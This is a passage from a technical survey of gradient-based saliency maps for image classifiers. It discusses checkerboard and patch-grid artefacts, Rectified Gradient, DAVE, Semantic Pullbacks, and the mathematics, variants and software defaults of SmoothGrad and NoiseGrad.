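Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) tested the guess about max-pooling in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They summarized the roughness of a gradient in a single number, the slope of a fitted line. They took the gradient's Fourier transform, which splits it into waves of different spatial frequencies, then averaged the amplitudes at each frequency over many images and all directions, and fitted a straight line to the averages. The slope is −1.8 if the amplitude falls evenly from 1.0 at $k = 0$ to 0.1 at $k = 1/2$, and zero if all frequencies are equally strong. A slope closer to zero means a rougher gradient.

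Muzellec and colleagues computed this slope at every layer of ResNet50, working back from the score to the pixels. It jumped towards zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable in between. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar profile, so the jumps can appear without training. When they used average-pooling instead, the slopes became clearly more negative and the visible checkerboard faded.

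Part of any jump in slope in the ResNet50 result could come from the change in array size. The gradient array doubles in width at each of these steps, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes are comparable only between arrays of the same size. Comparing the two networks at the same layer avoids this problem, but the swap replaced both the strided convolutions and the max-pooling, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

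Muzellec and colleagues' experiment on VGG16 is cleaner, since VGG16 shrinks the image only by max-pooling. Its convolutions gradually smoothed the gradient within each block, and each max-pooling layer made it rough again. With average-pooling, the gradient just after a pooling layer had less high-frequency content than the gradient after a convolution. They also varied the max-pooling stride. A stride of 1, which makes neighbouring windows overlap, reduced the fine detail, while increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

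This is good evidence that max-pooling roughens gradients. Muzellec and colleagues go further and treat the fine detail as noise, so they propose FORGrad, a low-pass filter for gradients. The pooling experiments alone do not support treating the detail as noise. A max-pooling network does ignore slight changes to the smaller values in a block, and an average-pooling network is a different classifier that depends on its pixels differently. The dots are most arbitrary where two values nearly tie, because a tiny change then moves the dot.

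Pooling cannot be the whole explanation either. In 2025 experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, softening the ReLU made maps smoother even though the pooling stayed the same. Vision transformers also have speckled maps, and they use no max-pooling.

### Irrelevant features behind open gates

A ReLU is on whenever its input is positive, even if the feature it carries is irrelevant to the class. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that this is the main cause of speckle. In a photo of a gazelle on grass, features from both the gazelle and the grass pass through the ReLUs, so the gradient flows back to both.

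Kim and colleagues showed that a gradient map can highlight something useless by pasting the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels into the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. The patch was identical in every image, so it could not help distinguish the classes. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% without the patch. Its gradient maps were still nonzero inside the patch, and the researchers concluded that such maps can be "untruthful".

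That conclusion is too strong. Because the patch never changed during training, nothing in training pushed the network to become insensitive to changes in it. The derivative describes how the score would respond if the patch did change, and it may well respond. The experiment shows that a network can be sensitive to pixels that are useless for its task.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off feature values inside the network in random order, either on the object or in the background. They tracked how far the correct class's score exceeded the highest score among the other classes. Switching off object features reduced this lead more, yet the feature maps seemed to retain background features about as readily as object features. They judged retention by eye and left the counting to future work.

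Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, makes the gates stricter in the backward pass. An ordinary ReLU with activation $a$ passes the incoming gradient $g$ back if $a > 0$. Rectified Gradient passes it back only if

$$a \cdot g > \theta,$$

where the product $a \cdot g$ estimates how much the unit contributes to the score. The threshold $\theta$ is a percentile of these products within each layer. At the 98th percentile, which Kim and colleagues used for their comparisons, only 2% of the units in a layer pass anything back. Suppose four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so if only one unit may pass its gradient back, it is the second. The third unit has a larger effect but lowers the score, and the fourth has the largest gradient but is off. At the pixels, the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel value and discards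 negative results.

With $\theta = 0$, this is the same as the older Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the image. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision. They argue that the proof does not cover their method, because the proof's assumptions fail when the threshold is a percentile of products. They also show that the maps change when an adversarial alteration changes the predicted class. But any percentile from 20 to 80 gave much the same maps as Guided Backpropagation, since most activations are zero. The method therefore seems to need a high threshold to avoid the reconstruction problem.

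Kim and colleagues then tested the rankings by retraining. They blanked out a fraction of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, retrained the network, and measured how accurate it was. If a map is good, removing its most important pixels should hurt accuracy a lot and removing its least important ones should hurt little. Lower is better in both columns:

| Ranking of pixels | Most important removed (area under accuracy curve) | Least important removed (area above accuracy curve) |
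|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient × image | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The raw gradient did no better than a random ranking. In the first column, most of the improvement comes from multiplying by the image and very little from the threshold. In the second column, most of the improvement comes from the threshold. So, at least for this small network, the method is best at finding pixels that the classifier doesn't need.

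Networks trained on ImageNet usually receive pixel values centred on zero, so a mid-grey pixel has a value near zero. Multiplying the gradient by that value makes the pixel almost disappear from the map, whatever its gradient. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrated this with photographs of great grey owls and recommended leaving the multiplication out.

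A hard threshold also leaves the map ragged. Kim and colleagues could compensate by dividing the gradient at max-pooling layers in proportion to the activations. In a block with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, those values would then receive 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the gradient, whereas ordinary backpropagation sends all of it to the 4.

### Patch grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer has a coarser built-in pattern. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses the same matrix $E$ to turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This is a convolution with width and stride 16, so the patches don't overlap. If the gradient at the token of patch $p$ is $g_p$, the gradient at its pixels is $E^\top g_p$. Every patch of the map is therefore a mixture of the same fixed textures. When neighbouring tokens have similar gradients, their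 patches show similar textures, which repeat every 16 pixels. Nothing in this step makes the map continuous across patch borders.

Bacha and George (2025) saw this patchwork with ViT-B/16, in maps of how training images influence a prediction, and traced it to the patch step. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues describe a related texture in gradient maps of the Swin transformer. It lines up with the local windows to which Swin restricts attention. They compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

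Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, designed an attribution method around these patterns. They start from the fact that nearly every transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. An attention layer, for instance, first works out from the tokens how much each should draw on the others, and then takes weighted sums. Such a layer has the form $F(x) = L(x)\,x + b$, and by the product rule a small change $dx$ gives

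$$dF = L(x)\,dx + \big(dL(x)\big)\,x.$$

The first term is the effective transformation, the matrix that the layer applied to this input. The second is the operator variation, which comes from the matrix changing. DAVE keeps only the first term.

A layer with one input shows why. Let $F(x) = x\,(1 + 0.01\sin 100x)$. The multiplier always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so $F(x)$ is almost equal to $x$. The derivative is

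$$1 + 0.01\sin 100x + x\cos 100x,$$

and near $x = 1$ the last term swings between about −1 and 1. The derivative therefore ranges from roughly 0 to 2, while the effective transformation hardly moves. In a ReLU the multiplier is 1 or 0 and stays constant until the unit switches, so there is no variation term to drop. This part of DAVE would leave the gradient of a plain ReLU network as it was.

The effective transformation still contains the patch grid. To remove it, Wróbel and colleagues move the image slightly, compute the map, move the map back, and average over many such moves. Each move combines a rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to a tenth of the image's width (about 22 pixels), and a mirror flip half the time. The grid is fixed to the frame, so it lands somewhere different each time the map moves back, and it averages out. The dog's ear returns to the same place. The method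 also adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to each copy, as SmoothGrad does, and multiplies the result by the image:

$$\text{DAVE}(x) = x \odot \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big[t^{-1}\,W\big(t(x+\varepsilon)\big)\Big].$$

Here $W$ is the effective transformation of the whole network, $t$ is a random move, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over moves and noise, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The published results use 50 samples per image.

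For the main test, Wróbel and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a mosaic and measured what percentage of the positive attribution for a class fell in the correct photograph. An uninformative map would score about 25. The two strongest earlier methods, AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP, were both made for transformers:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
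| Gradient × image | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Better of AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP | 58.4 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

SmoothGrad scored about the same as the unsmoothed gradient, so averaging over noise probably explains little of DAVE's advantage. DAVE beat the best earlier method by a large margin on the two DeiT models and by a small margin on the other two. A second test measured the share of attribution inside a box around the object. DAVE came first on three models and third on ViT-B, where it scored 78.6% and the best method, Chefer-LRP, scored 80.8%.

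Both tests measure location, and they show that DAVE highlights the right photograph and usually the right object, which the raw gradient mostly fails to do in the mosaics. They don't measure whether the fine detail DAVE shows within the object is correct, although that detail is the method's main claimed advantage.

### Softening the gates in the backward pass only

The effective transformation is also the starting point of Semantic Pullbacks, a family of methods from *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025). The paper calls the resulting map a pullback because it carries the class score back to the pixels through the matrices that the network applied. For networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, the pullback is identical to the raw gradient, so it has the same speckle. The methods therefore soften these two operations, but only in the backward pass,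 so the classifier's predictions don't change.

At a ReLU with input $z$, the hard gate of 0 or 1 becomes $\Phi(z/T)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the temperature $T$ sets how gradual the gate is. With their default $T = 0.6$, a unit that is barely off at $z = -0.3$ passes back 31% of its gradient, one barely on at $z = 0.3$ passes 69%, and one at $z = 3$ passes practically all of it. At max-pooling, each value in the block receives a share proportional to $e^{z/T}$, with $T = 0.3$:

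| Value in the block | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Softened share | 54% | 39% | 4% | 3% |

When positions nearly tie, the gradient now splits almost equally among them, so a slight change in the image no longer moves all of it from one position to another.

The softened gate uses $\Phi$ because $\Phi(z/T)$ is the average value of a ReLU's gate when its input varies around $z$ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $T$. One softened pass therefore approximates an average over many nearby images, using about as much compute as a single gradient. The approximation assumes that the units vary independently, which is doubtful for neighbouring units that depend on overlapping pixels.

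Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures, including the plain map and SmoothGrad. They tested each procedure on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks (ResNet50, VGG11 and the transformer PVT) and five measures, which gave 60 comparisons. Pullbacks were better in 46, worse in seven and not clearly different in seven. Five of the seven worse results came from PVT.

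The most informative of the five measures is infidelity, the average squared error when the map is used to predict how much the original classifier's class score will change after patches of the image are replaced. On ResNet50, softening the plain gradient map cut this error from 83.3 to 6.0. The exact derivative has no special advantage on this measure because the changes to the image are large. The softened map was also about eight times more stable under slight changes to the image.

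One result counts against softening. Satkiewicz and colleagues computed the correlation between an image's map for its true class and its map for a random other class, which should be weak if maps are specific to a class. The average was close to zero with and without softening, but softening raised the spread on ResNet50 from 0.23 to 0.42, so an individual image's two maps often resembled each other, or each other's negative, more strongly than before. For the iterated version of their method, they suggest that different classes share visual features. Raising the ReLU temperature towards 1, which softens the gates further, made maps more stable but lowered both measures that correlate attribution with changes in the score.

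### What an altered backward pass describes

The raw gradient gives the effect of very small changes in the input. A map made with an altered backward pass is not guaranteed to do so, even if it looks clean. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied several methods to a network with a single random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, and got pictures that looked like the output of an edge detector. The network was untrained, so the outlines came from the convolution and the photograph.

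Multiplying the unsoftened pullback by the image and summing over all pixels gives exactly the class score, apart from constant terms. The pullback therefore divides the score among the pixels, but it holds every gate and attention weight fixed, so it can miss pixels that matter. If $S = x_1 x_2$ and $x_2$ is treated as a gate on $x_1$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$ but the pullback is $(x_2, 0)$. The second pixel gets no credit, even though setting it to zero would make the score zero. If $x_1$ were the gate, the first pixel would get no credit, so the split depends on which part of the formula is treated as the matrix and which as the input. In an attention layer, a pixel gets no credit for affecting where the network attends.

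The map $(x_2, 0)$ is not the gradient of any function, either. Its second component is zero, so the function could not depend on $x_2$, and neither could its slope in $x_1$. An altered map therefore may not be the exact gradient of any smoother classifier. Softening the gates, or averaging over moves as DAVE does, also loses the exact sum. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns they remove contribute to the model's overall behaviour, but remove them because they reveal little about an individual prediction.

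Herdt and colleagues also built their four-shift average into the forward pass, so that the smoother gradient was the exact gradient of the modified network. This made ResNet34 a much worse classifier, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 73.3% to 53.3%. ResNet50's accuracy fell less, from 76.2% to 73.0%.

Herdt and colleagues had more success with a trained surrogate, a second network whose gradient is used in place of the original's. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions around a smooth resizing step, and trained these parts to reproduce the original outputs. The surrogate of ResNet50 was 76.1% accurate, almost the same as the original, and the surrogates' maps had less checkerboard. The researchers then scored maps from hidden layers, made with DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a reference. Averaged over their ImageNet networks, insertion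 scores improved by 2%, but deletion scores got 12% worse. They suggest that the original networks rely on some pixels more than others because of their strides, while the surrogates rely on pixels more evenly. If so, part of the checkerboard was accurate information about the original classifier, and the smoother maps left it out.

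## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image

SmoothGrad leaves the network and its backward pass alone and changes the image instead. It makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, computes the raw gradient map of every copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S_c\big(x + \varepsilon^{(j)}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies. Each $\varepsilon^{(j)}$ is an array with one number for every pixel and colour channel, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level.

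Smilkov and colleagues recommended in 2017 that $\sigma$ be 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. On a scale of 256 grey levels, that is 26 to 51 levels, so the noise is easy to see. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. A SmoothGrad map made from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient map.

Smilkov et al. evaluated SmoothGrad by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged that it highlighted the object more and the background less than the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients did. For pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they scaled the maps for the two classes to the same range and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best. They did not attempt a numerical score because nobody knows what the correct map is. The benefit was largest for objects on a uniform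 background, which they could not explain, and they allowed that the noise might work in some other way, such as by affecting some textures more than others.

Bacha and George still used SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 copies in October 2025. But numerical tests of the method have given mixed results, and in DAVE's 2026 mosaic tests it did about as well as the unsmoothed gradient.

### The exact gradient of a smoother score

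Averaging and differentiating are both linear operations, so their order can be swapped. The average gradient over all possible noise is the gradient of the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla S_\sigma(x).$$

The function $S_\sigma$ is the class score convolved with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ in the space of images. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this. The kinks in a ReLU network don't invalidate the result, because the score is continuous and a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on a kink.

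With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is the raw gradient map of a surrogate classifier, whose class score is the original's average score over noisy versions of the image. This gives SmoothGrad a firmer basis than most methods that alter the backward pass, since their maps may not be the gradient of any function. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, states the general rule that averages of this kind are unbiased estimates of the smoothed function's gradient but biased estimates of the original's. Using more copies does not remove that bias, because the surrogate is still a different classifier.

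In the two-pixel network from earlier, $S = x_1 + x_2 + 4\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, averaging over noisy copies makes the gradient change gradually across the kink instead of jumping. At $(0.500, 0.501)$ the raw gradient is $(1,1)$, and raising the first pixel by 0.002 changes it to $(5,-3)$. With noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, the ReLU is on for almost exactly half the copies of either image. The average gradient is $(2.99, -0.99)$ before the change and $(3.01, -1.01)$ after it, so the two maps would look identical.

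For a ripple, the effect depends on its frequency. The average of $\sin(\omega(x+\varepsilon))$ over the noise is

$$e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}\,\sin(\omega x),$$

so noise acts as a low-pass filter on how the score varies from image to image. Take the rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ and $\sigma = 0.03$. The factor is $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011, and the smoothed function is $x + 0.0011\sin(100x)$. Its derivative is $1 + 0.11\cos(100x)$. The swing around 1 has fallen from 10 to about 0.11, and a slope that ran from −9 to 11 now stays between 0.89 and 1.11. A slower ripple with $\omega = 10$ would keep 96% of its height.

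Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a ripple with frequency $\omega$ by $\omega$, and averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. The product is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$ and falls off on both sides. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* describes this combination as a band-pass filter, so $\sigma$ also determines which variations the map emphasises.

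If the length of the raw gradient never exceeds $G$, moving the image a Euclidean distance $r$ changes the ideal SmoothGrad map by at most $Gr/\sigma$, regardless of the number of pixels. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* proves a bound of this form for noise added to a network's weights, and the same argument works for pixels. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives half that bound, $Gr/(2\sigma)$, which is too small. For example, two ReLUs can compute $|x|$, which has $G = 1$, and near zero its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$, above the $0.5/\sigma$ that the smaller bound allows.

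Even the correct bound is of little use for changes to a whole photograph. The invisible noise in Smilkov and colleagues' 2017 plot moved the image a distance of about 5. At that distance and $\sigma = 0.15$, the bound is more than $30G$, but two gradients can never differ by more than $2G$. The bound is informative only for much smaller changes, such as altering a single pixel slightly.

### How many copies are enough

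SmoothGrad estimates the average over all possible noise from a finite number of noisy copies. If a pixel's derivative varies between copies with standard deviation $\tau$, the average of $n$ copies is typically off by $\tau/\sqrt{n}$. That is 45% of $\tau$ with 5 copies, 14% with 50 and 7% with 200. Halving the error takes four times the computation, which fits the diminishing returns that Smilkov and colleagues saw by eye.

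The error in a SmoothGrad average can be almost as large as the smoothed slope it estimates. At $x = 0$ the smoothed slope of the rippled line is 1.11, but the slopes at individual noisy points have a standard deviation of 7.1, so an average over 50 points has a typical error of 1.0. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 points.

Some of the speckle left in a 50-copy map may therefore come from the sampling. A second run with fresh noise is a simple way to check, because speckle from sampling changes between runs and the rest stays the same.

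Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, work out a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray. If a pixel's derivative always lies in an interval of width $R$, an error of at most $t$ with probability $1-\delta$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

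copies. For an error of a tenth of $R$ with 95% probability, that is 185 copies, and 50 copies guarantee only about a fifth of $R$. For gradients, the known limits on $R$ grow with the size of the network's weights. Binder and colleagues show that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network in shares, avoids this dependence.

Larger photographs do not need many more copies, because Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the error of a whole map depends only on the logarithm of the number of pixel values. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a worst-case bound, so real maps often settle with fewer copies.

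### Why this is not a blur across pixels

The Gaussian in SmoothGrad has a width measured in grey levels, while a blur has a width $s$ measured in pixels. To see the difference, suppose someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random order and rewired the network's first layer to match. The class scores would stay the same, and so would the SmoothGrad map apart from the new order, because the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise everywhere else. A blur would give a different result, because it would now mix pixels from distant parts of the original picture.

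SmoothGrad therefore has no smoothing prior, meaning it does not assume that neighbouring pixels have similar importance. If a SmoothGrad map is smoother across the picture than the raw gradient map, that is because of how the network responds to noise.

Averaging cancels speckle that differs from one noisy copy to the next. For example, when a max-pooling layer takes the larger of two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.5, the first receives the whole gradient. With noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ on each pixel, the first is still larger in 68% of copies, so the averaged gradient splits 68 to 32. Averaging therefore spreads dots that depended on near ties over the neighbouring pixels.

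Averaging preserves any gradient pattern that is the same in every noisy copy, such as the stripes of the four-pixel linear classifier. It also preserves the 1, 2, 1, 2 pattern of a strided convolution when nothing else in the network changes with the image. The two-pixel network's averaged gradient of $(3,-1)$ is very stable from image to image but still has opposite signs at neighbouring pixels.

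Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the scattered pixels are central to the decision or the derivative merely fluctuates. Speckle that disappears under averaging comes from fluctuations in the derivative, at least when considering changes to the image as large as the noise. Any speckle that remains after averaging over enough noisy copies is a steady feature of how the score responds to noisy versions of the photograph, and blurring it away would need a separate justification.

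### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". This seems to contradict the convolution identity. They expanded the average in a Taylor series, which for a function of one input with derivative $g$ is

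$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\varepsilon)\big] = g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,g''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,g''''(x) + \dots$$

The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric. Seo and colleagues looked for a term for a smoothed gradient and found only the original gradient plus higher derivatives. They suggested that these higher derivatives might explain why the maps look better.

But the series as a whole is the smoothed gradient. For the ripple's derivative, $10\cos(100x)$, differentiating twice multiplies it by −10,000. With $\sigma = 0.03$ the series becomes

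$$10\cos(100x)\,\big(1 - 4.5 + 10.1 - 15.2 + 17.1 - \dots\big),$$

and the bracket adds up to $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011. The first term is the full-sized ripple and the next several are larger still, yet their sum is 90 times smaller than the first. No single term does the smoothing.

The series also requires a score that can be differentiated many times, and a ReLU network's score can't be. Inside a linear region all the higher derivatives are zero, so the formula would make SmoothGrad equal to the raw gradient. For the two-pixel network it would give $(1,1)$ instead of $(3,-1)$. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and argue that neural networks can approximate smooth functions closely. This does not justify using the formula, because two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart, as with the rippled and straight lines.

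The claim is still literally true. SmoothGrad does not change the classifier, whose own gradient remains as erratic as before. An average over finitely many copies isn't perfectly smooth either. If we reuse the same 50 noise arrays as the image changes, each kink becomes 50 smaller ones at shifted positions. In the two-pixel network, the jump of 4 in each derivative becomes 50 jumps of 0.08.

### A straight-line fit to the class score

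The identity has a second form that contains no gradients. Instead of differentiating the score, one can differentiate the Gaussian that weights it. The result, known as Stein's lemma, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\, S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between the noise at pixel $i$ and the class score, divided by the variance of the noise. This is also the formula for a slope in ordinary linear regression. A least-squares fit of the class score as a linear function of the noise, over a very large number of noisy copies, would have the SmoothGrad map as its coefficients.

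Agarwal and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2021 to connect two families of explanation methods. SmoothGrad belongs to one family, and LIME, a popular method, belongs to the other. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Their variant, C-LIME, alters the input with Gaussian noise, fits a linear model, and omits LIME's distance weighting and its preference for models with few features. In expectation, C-LIME gives the same output as SmoothGrad.

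In the regression view, a SmoothGrad map gives the slope of the line that best predicts the score over the whole cloud of noisy copies. The raw gradient is the slope of a tangent, which is accurate for small enough changes. For the rippled line at $x = 0$, the true rise over a step of 0.03 is 0.044. The tangent predicts a rise of 0.33, and the fitted line predicts 0.033.

"Best" here means the smallest average squared error among linear functions, and that error may still be large. For example, the fitted slope for the score $x^2$ at $x = 0$ is zero, even though any sizeable change to $x$ raises the score. The fit also minimizes error for only one kind of change, independent noise added to every pixel at once, so it may not predict how the score changes when someone covers up the dog.

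Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on three tabular datasets with 2 to 15 features, using small networks with 10 units in each hidden layer. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 noisy copies, and SmoothGrad became stable sooner. The difference in computation would be far greater for a photograph. A least-squares fit with 150,528 coefficients needs more copies than coefficients to have a unique solution, whereas each backward pass computes all the derivatives.

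### Absolute values, squares and variances

Many programs take the absolute values of the derivatives before averaging them. The convolution identity then fails, because taking absolute values is not a linear operation and can give a different result before averaging than after. In the two-pixel network, the second pixel's derivative is 1 in half the copies and −3 in the other half. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, while averaging the signed derivatives gives −1, which has an absolute value of 1.

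The averaged absolute values are not the gradient of any function. Let $p$ be the probability that the ReLU is on, which rises with $x_1 - x_2$ at rate $p'$. The signed average is $(1 + 4p,\ 1 - 4p)$, and the average of absolute values is $(1 + 4p,\ 1 + 2p)$. In the gradient of a smooth function, the first component must change with $x_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $x_1$. For the signed average, both rates are $-4p'$. For the average of absolute values, they are $-4p'$ and $2p'$, so the condition fails.

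Two variants go further in the same direction. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives. VarGrad, from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, maps their variance across the noisy copies. For each pixel's derivative $g_i$, a standard identity connects them to plain SmoothGrad:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[g_i]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g_i).$$

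The squared variant is thus the square of the SmoothGrad map plus the VarGrad map. The three small examples come out like this, with $\sigma = 0.15$ for the two classifiers and 0.03 for the rippled line at $x = 0$:

| | Four-pixel linear classifier | Two-pixel network | Rippled line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1) | 11 |
| SmoothGrad | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (3, −1) | 1.1 |
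| Average of absolute values | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 2) | 6.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (13, 5) | 51 |
| VarGrad | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 4) | 50 |

For the rippled line, almost all of the squared value is variance. It mainly reflects the ripple that signed averaging removes.

VarGrad is blank for a linear classifier, however much a pixel matters. Adding any linear function to a score shifts the gradient by the same amount in every copy, which leaves the variance unchanged. This supports the second claim of Seo and colleagues, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient at the image. For a smooth score and weak noise, its value at pixel $i$ is approximately

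$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2,$$

which measures how much the effect of pixel $i$ depends on the values of all the pixels, including its own. In a ReLU network the variance comes from the jumps at the kinks instead. Either way, a bright spot in a VarGrad map marks a pixel whose influence is changeable, which is not the same as large.

According to *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), the squared form of SmoothGrad was never published as a separate method but was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. In the paper's retraining tests, the squared form and VarGrad performed much better than plain SmoothGrad, so which form is used can affect a benchmark's outcome.

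The name SmoothGrad-Squared is also ambiguous. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average gradient, which ranks the pixels exactly as the absolute value of SmoothGrad does. This definition gives $(9, 1)$ for the two-pixel network, not $(13, 5)$.

Software defaults differ too. MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, uses 15% noise and 25 copies. By default, it squares the gradients, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of copies. The result is the root mean square divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many copies roughly halves every value. Rescaling the map for display hides this effect, but it remains when raw values are compared.

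Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, a tool for PyTorch networks, can compute the signed mean, the mean square or the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. By default, it computes the signed mean over only 5 copies, with a noise level of 1.0 in the units of the input. For pixels that run from 0 to 1, that noise level equals the whole range. Two researchers who report "SmoothGrad with default settings" may have computed quite different things if they used different tools.

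### Noise on the weights

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) applies noise to the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes the altered network's raw gradient map on the clean image, and averages the maps from many altered networks.

They had noticed that adding 10 to 20% noise to an image often pushes it across the boundary into another class, and they suspected that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from near that boundary, where the score is steepest. Changing the weights moves the boundary instead of the image.

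A NoiseGrad map is the exact gradient of a combined classifier, as is the average over Woerl and colleagues' 30 retrained networks. But NoiseGrad's networks are all perturbed versions of one trained network, so the map should keep more of that network's peculiarities. Because the random multipliers average to 1, the map for a linear classifier is again the classifier's own weights, including their alternating stripes.

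Bykov and colleagues increase the noise until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over random guessing. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy is 80 percentage points above chance, so its accuracy should fall to about 86%. For FusionGrad, which combines noisy weights with noisy images, they halve both noise levels. They found that 10 samples of each were enough. If every noisy image goes through every noisy network, as in their formula, one map requires 100 gradients.

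Their main test used handwritten digits pasted on randomly chosen photographs, so that only the digit could reveal the class:

| | Localization (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small image changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
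| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Noisy weights improved stability most, with FusionGrad cutting sensitivity to about a quarter of SmoothGrad's. All three kinds of averaging placed more of the map on the digit. The faithfulness correlations differed by at most 0.03, compared with a spread of about 0.15 within each method.

In 2025 Satkiewicz and colleagues combined FusionGrad with their softened ReLU gates, which approximate an average over noise in a single backward pass. They regard the two methods as complementary. Softened gates remove the jumps at individual units, while noisy images and weights also change which features the network computes.

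## How the noise level changes a SmoothGrad map

Raising the noise level σ removes more speckle from a SmoothGrad map, but it also changes which variations in the class score the map highlights. Two reasonable choices of σ can therefore give maps that mark different pixels as important.

### The band that σ selects

After differentiation and averaging, a ripple $\sin(\omega x)$ in the value of one pixel enters the SmoothGrad map with weight

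$$\omega\,e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The weight peaks at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, so doubling σ halves the frequency that gets the most weight. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, the ripple at that frequency completes one cycle over a change of $2\pi\sigma = 0.94$ in pixel value, nearly the whole range from black to white. A straight-line trend, by contrast, keeps its full slope at every σ.

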